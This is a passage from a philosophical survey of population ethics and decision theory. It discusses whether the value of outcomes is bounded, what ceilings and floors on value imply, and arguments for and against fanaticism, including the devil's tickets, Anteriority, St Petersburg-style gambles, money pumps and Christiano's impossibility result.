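If a view rejects separability, the best choice can depend on people whom nobody can affect. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people with welfare 1. One option raises them all to welfare 2, and the other leaves them at 1 and creates new people with welfare 1.5. The average view favours the first option however many people the second would create, because average welfare is 2 under the first and always below 1.5 under the second.

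Now add ten trillion people with welfare 1 who live in distant galaxies or the remote past. The first option raises the average for the whole world by about 0.001. The second raises it by more if it creates just over 20 billion people, so it becomes the better option, although nothing has changed for anyone the choice affects. Tarsney and Thomas prove that as the unaffected population grows, the average view's rankings come to match those of a critical-level view whose c is the average welfare of that population. Variable-value views behave similarly.

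They argue that the real unaffected population is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population, and may even be orders of magnitude larger than the population that could live in the part of the universe humanity can influence. If so, a ceiling on the value of the whole universe might make little difference in practice, because a curve that flattens over a vast range is almost straight over a short stretch of it. Someone could avoid this by putting a ceiling only on the value of the difference humanity makes. But Forethought objects that such a view can favour one option over another even when the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value.

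MacAskill's theory reduces this dependence without removing it, because remote lives matter only if they resemble the lives at stake. If trillions of exact copies of an Egyptian society had already existed, he says, it would seem natural to prefer creating something new. An infinite universe is a harder case because it might already contain endless examples of every kind of experience. The simplest version of the theory would then imply that no good change makes the world better. MacAskill leans towards using infinitesimal differences to break such ties.

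When an outcome's value is near a ceiling, adding even a vast number of excellent lives raises it by almost nothing. In the variable-value row of the table, B's first ten billion people would be worth 50 by themselves, but adding any number of people at welfare 100 to B's trillion would raise its value by less than 1. Raising everyone in B from welfare 100 to 101 would be better than adding any number of such people.

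A higher ceiling or a slower approach to it makes this result less severe, but weakens the protection against the Repugnant Conclusion. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, test this with the rank-discounted view, which gives the worst-off person the most weight and multiplies the weight by a constant factor β, slightly below 1, for each next better-off person. Adding a typical professor in a rich country to today's world lowers the weight of the about 182 million people who are better off. Even if none of them is more than 0.01% better off than the professor, β must exceed 0.99999995 for the addition not to make the world worse. With β that close to 1, about 1.03 million people at welfare 0.01 are better on this view than 100 people at welfare 100.

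They obtain a similar result for every view on which value is average welfare times a steadily flattening function of population. Suppose that ten trillion people will ever live, that their average welfare will be ten times the professor's, and that adding the professor still doesn't make the world worse. Then ten trillion lives at any positive level of welfare are better than ten billion lives at nearly ten times that level. These views still avoid the Repugnant Conclusion as Parfit stated it, since for some large and happy populations no number of drab lives would be better. But unless they imply that adding the professor makes the world worse, they accept many particular trades of the same kind. Spears and Stefánsson conclude that wanting to avoid repugnant trades is not a good reason to adopt these views.

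### Whether badness has a floor

The reasons for a ceiling don't easily apply to bad outcomes. A second *David* may matter less than the first, but a second person's agony doesn't seem to matter less because someone else has already suffered in the same way. Parfit considers this a strong objection to any view on which the goodness of additional lives diminishes towards a limit. He argues that the badness of more suffering never declines, so such a view can't plausibly cover bad lives, and restricting it to good lives isn't plausible either.

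An earlier pair of cases in Parfit supports the first half of this argument. In Hell One, ten innocent people suffer great agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, ten million people suffer equally great agony for fifty years minus a day. Hell Two contains almost a million times as much suffering and seems far worse, but the average view implies it is better because each person suffers slightly less.

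MacAskill's intuitions are more mixed. He is weakly inclined to think that a hell with many different tortures is worse than one in which everybody suffers the worst of them, which would be a reason to treat good and bad experiences alike. So by default, his theory limits how bad the world can be to the same degree as how good it can be. This leads to what he calls the "cheap suffering" problem. Suppose that a million units of one kind of suffering already exist. On the curve x/(1 + x), adding any more of it makes the world worse by less than a millionth. Adding one life with welfare 0.001, of a kind that doesn't yet exist, makes the world better by almost a thousandth. Creating that life along with a trillion more victims of the existing kind of suffering would therefore improve the world.

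A much deeper floor would make such cases rarer, but not impossible. If the floor is deeper than the ceiling is high, there is also some amount of suffering that no number of good lives, however varied, could outweigh. Forethought regards the theory's treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against it. Forethought had already concluded in *No Easy Eutopia* that any meaningful lower bound seems implausible, partly because a view with one could imply that we should add vast further suffering for a small good.

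Removing the floor while keeping the ceiling also causes problems. The worst possible outcomes could then be astronomically worse than the best ones are good, and someone who maximizes expected value might have to devote everything to preventing them, however unlikely they were. It would also imply a mirror image of the Repugnant Conclusion, in which an outcome with enormous suffering is better than one with a far larger number of blissful lives plus sufficiently many lives only just worse than nothing. And however much suffering an outcome contained, accepting it for certain would be better than taking a near-certain chance of utopia with a minuscule risk of sufficiently greater suffering.

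## The case for preferring tiny chances of enormous value

*Fanaticism* is the view that for every finite value v, however large, and every probability ε above zero, however small, there is some finite value V such that getting V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting v for certain.

V may depend on v and ε, so fanaticism implies only that some prize would be large enough to justify a long shot, not that any particular long shot is worth taking. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000. The money would certainly save one life if spent on malaria prevention. It could instead fund research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future, but the donation would have only a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of making the research succeed. Fanaticism, combined with a linear view, implies that funding the research is still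 better if success would create enough blissful lives, even though the donation would almost certainly achieve nothing and the person it could have saved would die.

This claim is about gambles with given odds. It doesn't settle whether to pay a stranger who promises to save a quadrillion people by magic. Kaczmarek argues in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* that even a fanatic may ignore possibilities that outlandish.

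Fanaticism follows if value has no upper bound and the prospect with the higher expected value is always better. For any guaranteed value v and any probability ε above zero, some outcome has a value V greater than v/ε. A chance ε of that outcome has an expected value of εV, which is more than v, so the gamble is better than v for certain. When ε is one in a million, V has to be more than a million times v. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that, conversely, a ceiling on value rules fanaticism out if expected value determines which prospect is better. For example, if no outcome is worth more than 1, a one-in-a-million chance of anything is worth at most 0.000001, which is less than a guaranteed 0.5.

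Ordinary caution about risk only increases how large V must be. Someone who maximizes the expected square root of value will prefer a one-in-a-million chance of V to a certain v once V exceeds a trillion times v. If utility is the logarithm of 1 + value and v is 1, V must have at least 301,030 digits, but a finite V is still enough. Within expected utility theory, only a bounded utility function avoids fanaticism.

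Many people take this as a reason to reject expected-value maximization. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study he cites, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. People who round small probabilities down to zero would find fanaticism absurd even if it were true. This reply only weakens an objection to fanaticism, and the positive case rests on arguments that don't assume expected-value maximization.

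### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on their deathbed. God gives them a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for 10 years, which works with probability 0.999. The next ticket is for 100 years and works with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each further trade multiplies the years by 10 and lowers the chance that the ticket works by 0.1%.

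Every trade looks excellent, but after 693 trades the ticket is more likely to fail than to work. After 50,000, it offers a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and its owner almost certainly dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas generalize the story into a trilemma. Every theory of how good prospects are must have at least one of three features.

- *Recklessness* is their name for fanaticism.
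- *Timidity* means that some slight fall in the probability of a payoff is too much for any increase in its size to make up for, however strictly one defines "slight".
- *Non-transitivity* means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

To see why, suppose a theory isn't timid. Then there is some small percentage cut in probability that a large enough increase in the payoff can always outweigh. Repeating this trade, starting from a guaranteed payoff, eventually brings the probability below any positive number. If each cut is 0.1%, about 230,000 trades bring it below one in 10¹⁰⁰. Each trade gives a better prospect, so if betterness is transitive, the final tiny chance of an enormous payoff is better than the original guaranteed payoff, as fanaticism claims.

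The proof leaves open which of the three to accept. Some philosophers, notably Larry Temkin, deny transitivity, but most would rather give up almost anything else. That usually leaves a choice between fanaticism and timidity, and a ceiling on value would naturally explain timidity. Once a ticket's payoff is worth more than 99.9% of the ceiling, no larger payoff can justify another 0.1% fall in probability. In his book *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) says that opponents of fanaticism can simply deny that every trade is worthwhile. He thinks the tickets show that rejecting fanaticism is counterintuitive too, so intuition alone can't settle the matter.

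### Distant galaxies

Beckstead and Thomas also defend the devil's trades with an argument that doesn't rely on how attractive the trades look. Suppose that a galaxy beyond human influence contains a million happy people with probability 0.999, and nobody with probability 0.001. People here can choose between two projects. The small project creates a million happy people, but only if the distant galaxy is empty. The large project creates a trillion, but only if that galaxy is inhabited.

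| Happy people | Probability 0.999 | Probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| In the distant galaxy, whatever anyone does | 1 million | 0 |
| Created here by the small project | 0 | 1 million |
| Created here by the large project | 1 trillion | 0 |
| Everywhere, with the small project | 1 million | 1 million |
| Everywhere, with the large project | 1 trillion + 1 million | 0 |

Considering only what happens here, the large project seems clearly better, since it has 999 times the chance of creating a million times as many people. The last two rows describe one of the devil's trades, in which the small project guarantees a million people in total and the large project offers a 0.999 chance of just over a trillion. Anyone who would refuse that trade has to deny that the large project is better, solely because of a distant population that neither project affects. Changing the probabilities supports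 each of the later trades in the same way, and together these trades lead to fanaticism.

### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson makes a similar argument, the Egyptology objection. It is named after the old complaint that the average view makes our choices depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. He assumes the total view, which avoids this problem when comparing outcomes, but argues that the problem still arises when comparing gambles.

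The first step concerns Background Independence, his name for the principle that adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome of two prospects never changes which is better. Some ways of avoiding fanaticism violate it. Suppose someone maximizes expected utility, and a world with total value x has utility x/(1 + x). If the rest of history contributes nothing, a sure gain of 1 has utility 0.5 and is better than a 10% chance of gaining 100, which has an expected utility of 0.099. If ancient Egypt contributed 1,000 units, the 10% chance adds about nine times as much expected utility as the sure gain and becomes the better choice, so this person would need to know how much value ancient Egypt contributed in order to decide.

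The second step is for people who accept Background Independence but reject fanaticism. Suppose one of them holds that a sure gain of 1 is at least as good as a one-in-a-thousand chance of any gain, however large. Suppose also that the value of events in ancient Egypt follows a Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric and has heavy tails in both directions. The distribution is centred on zero, and half its probability lies within 1,000 units of zero.

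The sure gain of 1 raises the world's total value from below zero to at least zero only if Egypt's value falls between −1 and 0, which has a probability of about 0.0003. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10 million does so if the gamble pays off and Egypt's value falls between −10 million and 0, which has a probability of about 0.0005. The gamble therefore gives the world a better chance of reaching zero, and the same is true of every other level of value.

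One prospect is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. This principle is called *stochastic dominance*, and nearly all decision theories accept it. So the gamble is better when Egypt's value is uncertain in this way, though it wouldn't be if the decision-maker knew that value, whatever it was. For gambles with smaller probabilities, a wider distribution of Egypt's possible values has the same effect.

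Wilkinson's Indology objection adds the possibility of research. He replaces Egypt with the Indus Valley Civilisation, which flourished from about 3300 to 1300 BCE and about which historians know less. Suppose that years of study would reveal exactly how much value it contained. The opponent of fanaticism knows in advance that, whatever the answer, Background Independence would then lead them to judge the gamble no better than the sure gain. Yet until they do the research, stochastic dominance requires them to judge the gamble better. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

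The example needs a distribution with no lower limit, but no real Bronze Age society could have contained unlimited value or suffering. If the Indus Valley had a worst possible value, only the sure gain would guarantee a total at least one unit above it. Wilkinson allows that people may know enough about Egypt to rule out the troublesome distributions, but he thinks uncertainty about inhabited planets is a more realistic source of them.

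### Infinitely many outcomes

The distant-galaxy argument extends separability to uncertain prospects, so that adding the same background gamble to two options never changes which is better. Russell (2021) shows in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that this principle contradicts stochastic dominance if only the number of happy people matters and prospects can have infinitely many outcomes.

The proof uses three lotteries. Lottery W creates 2ⁿ happy people, where n is the number of flips it takes for a coin to land heads. This is a version of the St Petersburg gamble, so its expected payoff is infinite. Lotteries X and Y use the same n and one extra coin flip. If the extra coin lands heads, X creates one person and Y creates 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. If it lands tails, X and Y swap payoffs.

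| People created | Extra coin heads: n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | Extra coin tails: n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X has a 1/2 chance of creating one person, a 1/4 chance of creating three and a 1/8 chance of creating seven. At the same probabilities, W creates two, four and eight. By stochastic dominance, W is better than both X and Y. Separability then implies that W here and another copy of W in a distant galaxy are better than X here and Y there. But X and Y together always create exactly as many people as two copies of W, as the last row shows.

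So everyone who accepts stochastic dominance and counts only happy people must let some choices depend on distant lotteries that those choices don't affect. This weakens the distant-galaxy argument, because the dependence is not a problem only for opponents of fanaticism.

The Indology objection is weaker, because it relies on a principle that fanaticism itself violates. Russell calls this principle Negative Reflection: if one option wouldn't be better than another given any possible answer to some question, it isn't better now. Fanaticism implies that some gambles with infinitely many outcomes are better than every one of their own possible results. Suppose one of two independent gambles of this kind has slightly larger prizes, and so is better. Whatever it pays, the result will be worse than the other gamble, whose outcome is still unknown. Fanatics therefore also make judgements that they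 know they would give up if they learned more.

Negative Reflection also has trouble with outcomes that are hard to compare. Suppose neither a hike nor a show is better, and adding a free sticker to the hike doesn't change that. A coin is flipped. Option A gives the hike and a sticker on heads and the show on tails. Option B gives the show on heads and the plain hike on tails. A is better, because it offers the same chances plus a possible sticker. But however the coin lands, A's result is no better than B's, so Negative Reflection implies that A is not better. Anyone who thinks that some outcomes are incomparable therefore has a separate reason to doubt the principle.

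Defenders of fanaticism can fall back on narrower principles. Restricting separability to prospects with finitely many outcomes makes it consistent with stochastic dominance, and Russell proves that this version still leads to fanaticism if improvements in one region can always make up for losses in another. The distant-galaxy example requires no stronger principle. Russell doubts that the restriction is independently motivated, since the idea that unaffected galaxies are irrelevant applies equally to infinite lotteries.

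The Indology objection can't use the same restriction, because its background must have infinitely many outcomes. Russell replaces Negative Reflection with the *sure-thing principle*. According to this principle, if two prospects are equally good when some event doesn't happen, whichever is better when the event does happen is better overall. The principle, together with Background Independence and several weaker assumptions, implies fanaticism about gains or fanaticism about losses, but not necessarily both.

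For example, let n happy lives have utility −2⁻ⁿ, which rises from −1 towards 0 as n grows. Adding the same number of lives to every outcome multiplies all expected utilities by the same factor, so Background Independence holds. Utility never reaches 0, so the view isn't fanatical about gains. But if the same formula covers net losses, utility is −1,024 when n is −10 and about −1 million when n is −20. It falls without limit, so for any certain loss, a tiny risk of a large enough loss is worse. People who find fanaticism about losses easier to accept than fanaticism about gains could adopt such a view.

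A theory can also keep separability in full and reject fanaticism. Russell describes one that gives the nearby and distant parts of the world separate bounded utilities and adds them together. Distant events then never affect a choice about what happens here. But once a distant galaxy's utility is near its upper bound, no improvement there can make up for a large loss nearby, and moving happy people from one galaxy to another can change how good the world is.

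### The same chances for everyone

Tarsney considers another argument for fanaticism the most compelling, though it doesn't persuade him. Its central premise, *Anteriority*, is that two prospects are equally good if every possible person has the same chance of existing, and the same chance of each level of welfare, under both. If neither prospect is better for anyone, it is hard to see how one could be better overall.

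The argument also assumes transitivity and two other principles. The first is that adding enough people with good enough lives can make any outcome better than any other given outcome. The second is that one prospect is better than another if all its possible outcomes are better than all of the other's.

The proof compares a guaranteed good future with a gamble that will probably lead to a bad one. It uses four groups of possible people, each large and happy enough that adding it alone to the bad future would make that future better than the good one. There are four equally likely states.

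| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | good future | good future | good future | good future |
| Spread out | bad future + group A | bad future + group B | bad future + group C | bad future + group D |
| Concentrated | bad future + groups A, B, C and D | bad future | bad future | bad future |

The spread-out prospect is better than the guaranteed good future, because each of its possible outcomes is better than that future. The concentrated prospect offers a 25% chance of a very large happy population and a 75% chance of the bad future. Under both the spread-out and concentrated prospects, each member of the four groups has a 25% chance of existing, with the same welfare if they exist, and nobody else's chances differ. By Anteriority, these two prospects are equally good, so by transitivity the concentrated prospect is better than the guaranteed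 good future.

With a million states and a million groups, the same reasoning favours a one-in-a-million chance of a still larger population. As the probability shrinks, the population has to grow in proportion, as it would for someone maximizing the expected number of happy people. But the proof never multiplies a value by a probability.

The proof doesn't require unbounded value either. Tarsney notes that variable-value views accept the premise about adding people, even though each added person counts for less on them. Someone who bounds value in this way and maximizes expected value can avoid fanaticism only by rejecting Anteriority.

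But the premises of this argument also contradict one another in infinite cases, if adding bad lives can make things worse in the same way that adding good lives makes them better. Tarsney's proof is general, but a simple example is enough on the total view. Suppose there are infinitely many states, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and infinitely many groups of people, with sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Group n exists in state n and every later state. Under prospect P, each group has welfare 1 per person in the first state where it exists and −1 per person in all later states. Prospect Q reverses the signs.

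| State | Probability | Total welfare under P | Total welfare under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 − 1 = 1 | −2 + 1 = −1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 | −4 + 2 + 1 = −1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8 − 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 | −8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = −1 |

P always produces a total of 1 and Q always produces −1, so P must be better. But under P, each person in group 1 has a 1/2 chance of a good life in state 1 and a 1/2 chance of a bad life in some later state. Under Q, the chances are the same but the states are reversed. Each person in group 2 has a 1/4 chance of a good life and a 1/4 chance of a bad one under both prospects, and the pattern continues for every group. Anteriority therefore implies that P and Q are equally good. The contradiction disappears if the series of states ends, because the last group would then have only good lives under P and only bad ones under Q.

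Defenders can restrict Anteriority, or the principle that favours P, to prospects with finitely many outcomes. This doesn't affect the argument for fanaticism, which needs only finite cases. Such restrictions are common in mathematics. For example, rearranging an infinite series can change its total, but that is no reason to doubt that rearranging a finite sum never does. However, mathematicians can prove the finite rule, while the finite versions of separability and Anteriority rest on intuitions. Those intuitions seem just as strong in the infinite cases where at least one of the conflicting principles must fail.

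Tarsney prefers to give up Anteriority altogether. Applying it requires identifying the same person across possible outcomes, and he doubts that there is any morally significant fact about which possible person in one outcome is "the same" as someone in another. Without such facts, individual welfare can still determine how good each outcome is, but comparing prospects person by person makes no sense. He admits that this reason for giving up Anteriority is idiosyncratic.

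### The Great Escape

Tarsney also has a counterexample to Anteriority that involves no infinities. In it, a black hole will destroy all life on Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build only one starship, with one of two engines. Design 1 will work only if a certain physical theory is true, and Design 2 only if a rival theory is true. Scientists consider the theories equally likely. If the first is true, the universe is vast and almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations, all too far away to contact. If the second is true, the universe is much smaller and humanity is probably alone.

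Either design gives humanity a 50% chance of survival. The crew would be the same, and the choice has no known effect on any particular future person's chances, so Anteriority implies that the designs are equally good. Tarsney thinks it reasonable to prefer Design 2, even at some extra cost. With Design 1, there is a 50% chance that the starship fails in a universe where humanity was probably the only intelligent life. With Design 2, intelligent life will very probably continue somewhere whichever theory is true.

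He takes the case to show that people can reasonably care about the chance that the world as a whole turns out well enough, as well as each person's chances. The same concern explains why many people reject fanatical gambles. In the proof from Anteriority, the spread-out prospect guarantees an outcome better than the good future, while the concentrated one probably leads to the bad future. Someone who wants the world to go well enough has an obvious reason to prefer the spread-out prospect.

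A defender of Anteriority could reply that the example appeals to a value that belongs to no individual, the existence of intelligent life somewhere in the universe. If only welfare matters, and the lives saved would be equally good under either theory, both designs add the same number of good lives on average. The preference for Design 2 would then reflect that extra value and would be little evidence about attitudes to risk.

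The case also bears on the Egyptology objection. The choice of engine does not affect the distant civilisations, but they are the reason to prefer Design 2. If the universe were equally empty under both theories, there would be no reason to prefer either design. Anyone who shares Tarsney's judgement therefore already thinks that the better choice can depend on remote events nobody can influence, and has less reason to accept fanaticism to avoid that dependence.

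## Infinite expectations and the case for a bound

Opponents of fanaticism also have an argument that doesn't rest on how reckless the long shots look. It grew out of a game that the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713, now known as the St Petersburg game. A player flips a fair coin until it lands tails and then receives 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of flips. The chance that the game takes exactly n flips is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected payoff is

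½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

Someone who maximized expected wealth would pay any price to play. Yet half the time the game pays only $2, and the chance of winning more than $1,000 is one in 512. The expected payoff is infinite because of huge payoffs that almost never occur. If the bank could pay no more than 2⁴⁰ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, the expected payoff would be $41. The game's payoffs have a heavy tail. The chance of winning at least a given amount halves each time that amount doubles, as under a Pareto distribution with exponent 1, which also has an infinite mean.

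### Bernoulli's logarithm and Menger's payoffs

Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many, and he used the logarithm to describe how much less. If the utility of a payoff is its logarithm to base 2, the expected utility of the game is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + …, which equals 2. That is the utility of $4, so the game is worth $4. If utility is instead the square root of the payoff, as Gabriel Cramer had suggested ten years earlier, the game is worth $5.83.

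These figures ignore the money a player already has. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, credit Laplace with the modern form of the calculation, which takes the logarithm of the player's wealth after buying the ticket and collecting the prize. By that method, someone with $1,000 would pay about $11 to play and a millionaire about $21.

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that the problem returns with larger prizes. If the prize is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, for example, its base-2 logarithm is 2ⁿ.

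| Flips | Probability | Original prize | Its utility | Menger's prize | Its utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | 1 | $4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | 2 | $16 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | 3 | $256 | 8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | 4 | $65,536 | 16 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $32 | 5 | $4.3 billion | 32 |

Each row now contributes 1 to expected utility, so expected utility is infinite again. The same method works for any utility function without an upper limit, because for each n there is some prize with a utility of at least 2ⁿ. If utility is the square root of the dollar amount, for instance, a prize of 4ⁿ dollars is enough. The method fails only if utility is bounded. If no prize has a utility above 1, for example, no gamble can have an expected utility above 1. Many economists concluded that utility functions must be bounded.

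Peters and Gell-Mann object that Menger ignored the price of the ticket. Under logarithmic utility, losing everything is infinitely bad, so someone with $1,000 would never pay $1,004 or more for Menger's game, because they might win only the smallest prize, $4, and be left with nothing. This is correct, but it limits only what players will pay out of their own wealth. The same person would still pay $1,003.99, and would still prefer a free ticket to any guaranteed sum.

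Peters and Gell-Mann also argue that utility needs no bound because the amount of money in the world is limited. They prefer to judge gambles by how fast wealth grows over many rounds. A choice between whole futures can't be followed by another bet, and they say their methods give little insight into such cases.

### A gamble better than all its results

Menger's argument assumes that people maximize expected utility. A more general version assumes only fanaticism, transitivity and stochastic dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. A dominating prospect can still turn out worse. For example, a ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads dominates one that pays $9 if it lands tails, but the second ticket pays more on tails. The argument for the principle is that the dominated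 prospect gives no better chance of reaching any level of value.

Given any good outcome O₁, fanaticism implies that there is an outcome O₂ so good that a 1/4 chance of it, and otherwise nothing, is better than O₁ for certain. There is then an O₃ such that a 1/8 chance of it is better than O₂ for certain, an O₄ such that a 1/16 chance of it is better than O₃ for certain, and so on. For someone who maximizes expected value, the first five outcomes could have values of 1, 5, 41, 657 and 21,025. A more cautious fanatic would need larger values, but large enough values would always exist.

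Suppose a player flips a coin until it lands tails, and gets Oₙ if that happens on flip n. This gamble is better than getting O₂ for certain. It gives a 1/8 chance of O₃ and something better than nothing otherwise, so it dominates a 1/8 chance of O₃ and nothing otherwise, which is already better than O₂. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the gamble is better than every result it could have.

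### The blue and green coins

A *money pump* is a series of choices in which someone who follows their own preferences predictably does worse than they could have done. Tarsney builds one for fanatics, using a blue coin and a green coin. Each of the three gambles runs until its coin first lands tails. The table gives the value of the results, using the numbers above.

| Flips until tails | Probability | Green | Modest blue | Generous blue |
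|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 5 | 41 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 5 | 41 | 657 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 41 | 657 | 21,025 |

A fanatic must first choose between the two blue gambles. If she takes the modest one, she keeps the result. If she takes the generous one, she sees how the blue coin lands and may then exchange her result for the green gamble, whose coin nobody has flipped yet.

Suppose she takes the generous gamble and the blue coin lands tails on the second flip, giving her 657. She thinks the green gamble is better than 657 for certain, so she exchanges. She would do the same after any other result, because she thinks the green gamble is better than every outcome in the series, and she can foresee this before the blue coin is flipped. So for her, taking the generous gamble amounts to taking the green one. She chooses the modest gamble instead, because it dominates the green one, giving one step more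 at each probability. But if she had taken the generous gamble and kept the result, she would have done better however the blue coin landed.

The argument assumes that gambles can have infinitely many possible results, and it uses five principles.

- *Stochastic dominance* and *transitivity* govern her preferences.
- *Preferential choice* requires her to take the option she prefers when no further choice will follow.
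- *Sophisticated choice* requires her to treat her own predictable later choices as fixed when she makes an earlier one.
- *Non-domination* says that someone with rational preferences, who reasons correctly about her later choices, will never take a step that leads only to dominated plans.

If she gave up preferential choice, she could decide at the start to keep the generous gamble's result and then stick to that plan. But it is hard to explain why an earlier decision should bind her when she now prefers something else and has made no mistake.

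Giving up sophisticated choice doesn't help. In Russell and Isaacs (2020), *Infinite Prospects*, Lin owns a St Petersburg ticket and values money linearly. A stranger offers her an equivalent ticket plus $100 in exchange for hers, and she spends $50 on the trip to collect it. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket, still unresolved, now seems worth more than $116, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done so whatever the other ticket had paid.

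In a variant, the stranger comes to Lin, tells her what her own ticket has paid, and offers to exchange it for an unresolved one if she adds $100. If Lin thinks ahead, she realises that she will accept the offer whatever her ticket has paid. She therefore pays $50 to avoid the meeting, although she could have listened and refused without paying anything.

Tarsney thinks a defender of fanaticism would do best to deny non-domination. Perhaps nobody can avoid every such loss when the possibilities are infinite, and the fanatic is just unlucky that she can't control her later choices. Russell and Isaacs consider two arguments for this kind of excuse. In some infinite puzzles, every plan is dominated by another, so nobody can be blamed for following a dominated one. This excuse doesn't apply to the blue and green coins, because keeping the generous gamble's result is the only plan that guarantees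 at least 41, so no other plan dominates it.

The other argument treats a person at different times like different people who each choose rationally but do badly together. Because this argument doesn't depend on infinity, it would equally excuse people who lose money in finite cases by violating the ordinary sure-thing principle, and those losses are one of the main reasons for accepting that principle. Someone who defends expected utility theory with money pumps therefore can't easily dismiss this money pump.

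### Christiano's contradiction

The money pump shows that acting on fanatical preferences can leave someone worse off. In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Christiano derives a contradiction from three assumptions about which lotteries are better than others. He doesn't assume that the ranking is complete or transitive, or that a utility function exists.

- *Antisymmetry.* No two lotteries are each better than the other.
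- *Unbounded utilities.* There is an endless series of outcomes X₀, X₁, X₂, X₃, … in which each outcome from X₁ on is worse than an even chance of the next one or X₀, and X₀ is worse than an even chance of X₁ or X₀.
- *Dominance.* If each lottery in a finite or infinite list is better than the corresponding lottery in another list, then mixing the first list is better than mixing the second with the same probabilities.

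The proof needs only one lottery,

L = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + ¹⁄₁₆X₃ + …

Because its chances of X₀ can be divided among the other terms, the same lottery can be written as

L = ½(½X₀ + ½X₁) + ¼(½X₀ + ½X₂) + ⅛(½X₀ + ½X₃) + …

The first bracket is better than X₀, the second is better than X₁, and so on. By dominance, L is better than ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + …, which is L itself, but antisymmetry rules out anything being better than itself.

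The dominance assumption is stronger than stochastic dominance, because it compares infinite mixtures of lotteries with one another. If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, it is enough to make the weaker assumption that a mixture of lotteries, each better than a given outcome, is itself better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. Suppose a gamble pays 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. If we group the payoffs in pairs, the first pair contributes ½ − ¾, or −¼, to expected value, the next contributes −⁹⁄₁₆, and every later pair is also negative, so the weaker assumption implies that the gamble is worse than zero. But if we leave the first payoff on its own and pair the rest, the first payoff contributes ½, the next pair contributes ⅜, and every later pair is also positive, so the gamble is better than zero. A total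 view that counts both happiness and suffering without limit allows gambles like this one.

Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utilities, though he notes that utilities describe what someone cares about, and it isn't clear that a theorem can give people a reason to care about something else. For anyone who keeps unbounded utilities, he suggests no longer using probabilities to describe uncertainty, or at least no longer trying to rank lotteries.

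His result rules out an endless series of ever-greater stakes, but not enormous stakes as such. In his example, only three outcomes are possible, and someone always prefers the lottery with the greater chance of the best one, however small the difference, using the chance of the second best only to break ties. These preferences treat the best outcome as infinitely more important than the others, yet satisfy all his other assumptions. Russell and Isaacs likewise say that they object to preferences that give rise to the St Petersburg paradox, not to infinite utilities.

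### Restricting the gambles or the principles

Every version of the argument uses a gamble with infinitely many possible results. An obvious response is to exclude such gambles, or only those with infinite expected value. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory involves only finite mixtures of lotteries, and several commenters on Christiano's post saw no problem with unbounded utilities if extremely good outcomes are improbable enough. *Utility need not be bounded* similarly revises Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility to allow unbounded utility, but admits the St Petersburg game only as a "second-class citizen".

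But reasonable beliefs can themselves amount to such a gamble. Uncertainty about the risk of extinction can make the expected length of the future infinite, unless we are certain that physics limits it. Christiano thinks that, under his own beliefs, the number of happy people there might be has no finite expectation. Excluding these gambles to preserve a theory of choice would therefore mean restricting what people may believe about the world.

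A more common response is to keep the gambles and restrict the principles, as defenders of separability and Anteriority do when those principles lead to contradictions in infinite cases. Ord (2025) goes further in *Evaluating the Infinite* and tries to work out how much the gambles are worth. He attributes part of the paradox to treating all infinite totals as equal. On the usual approach, the St Petersburg game and a 50% chance to play it both have an expected value of ∞, so neither counts as better.

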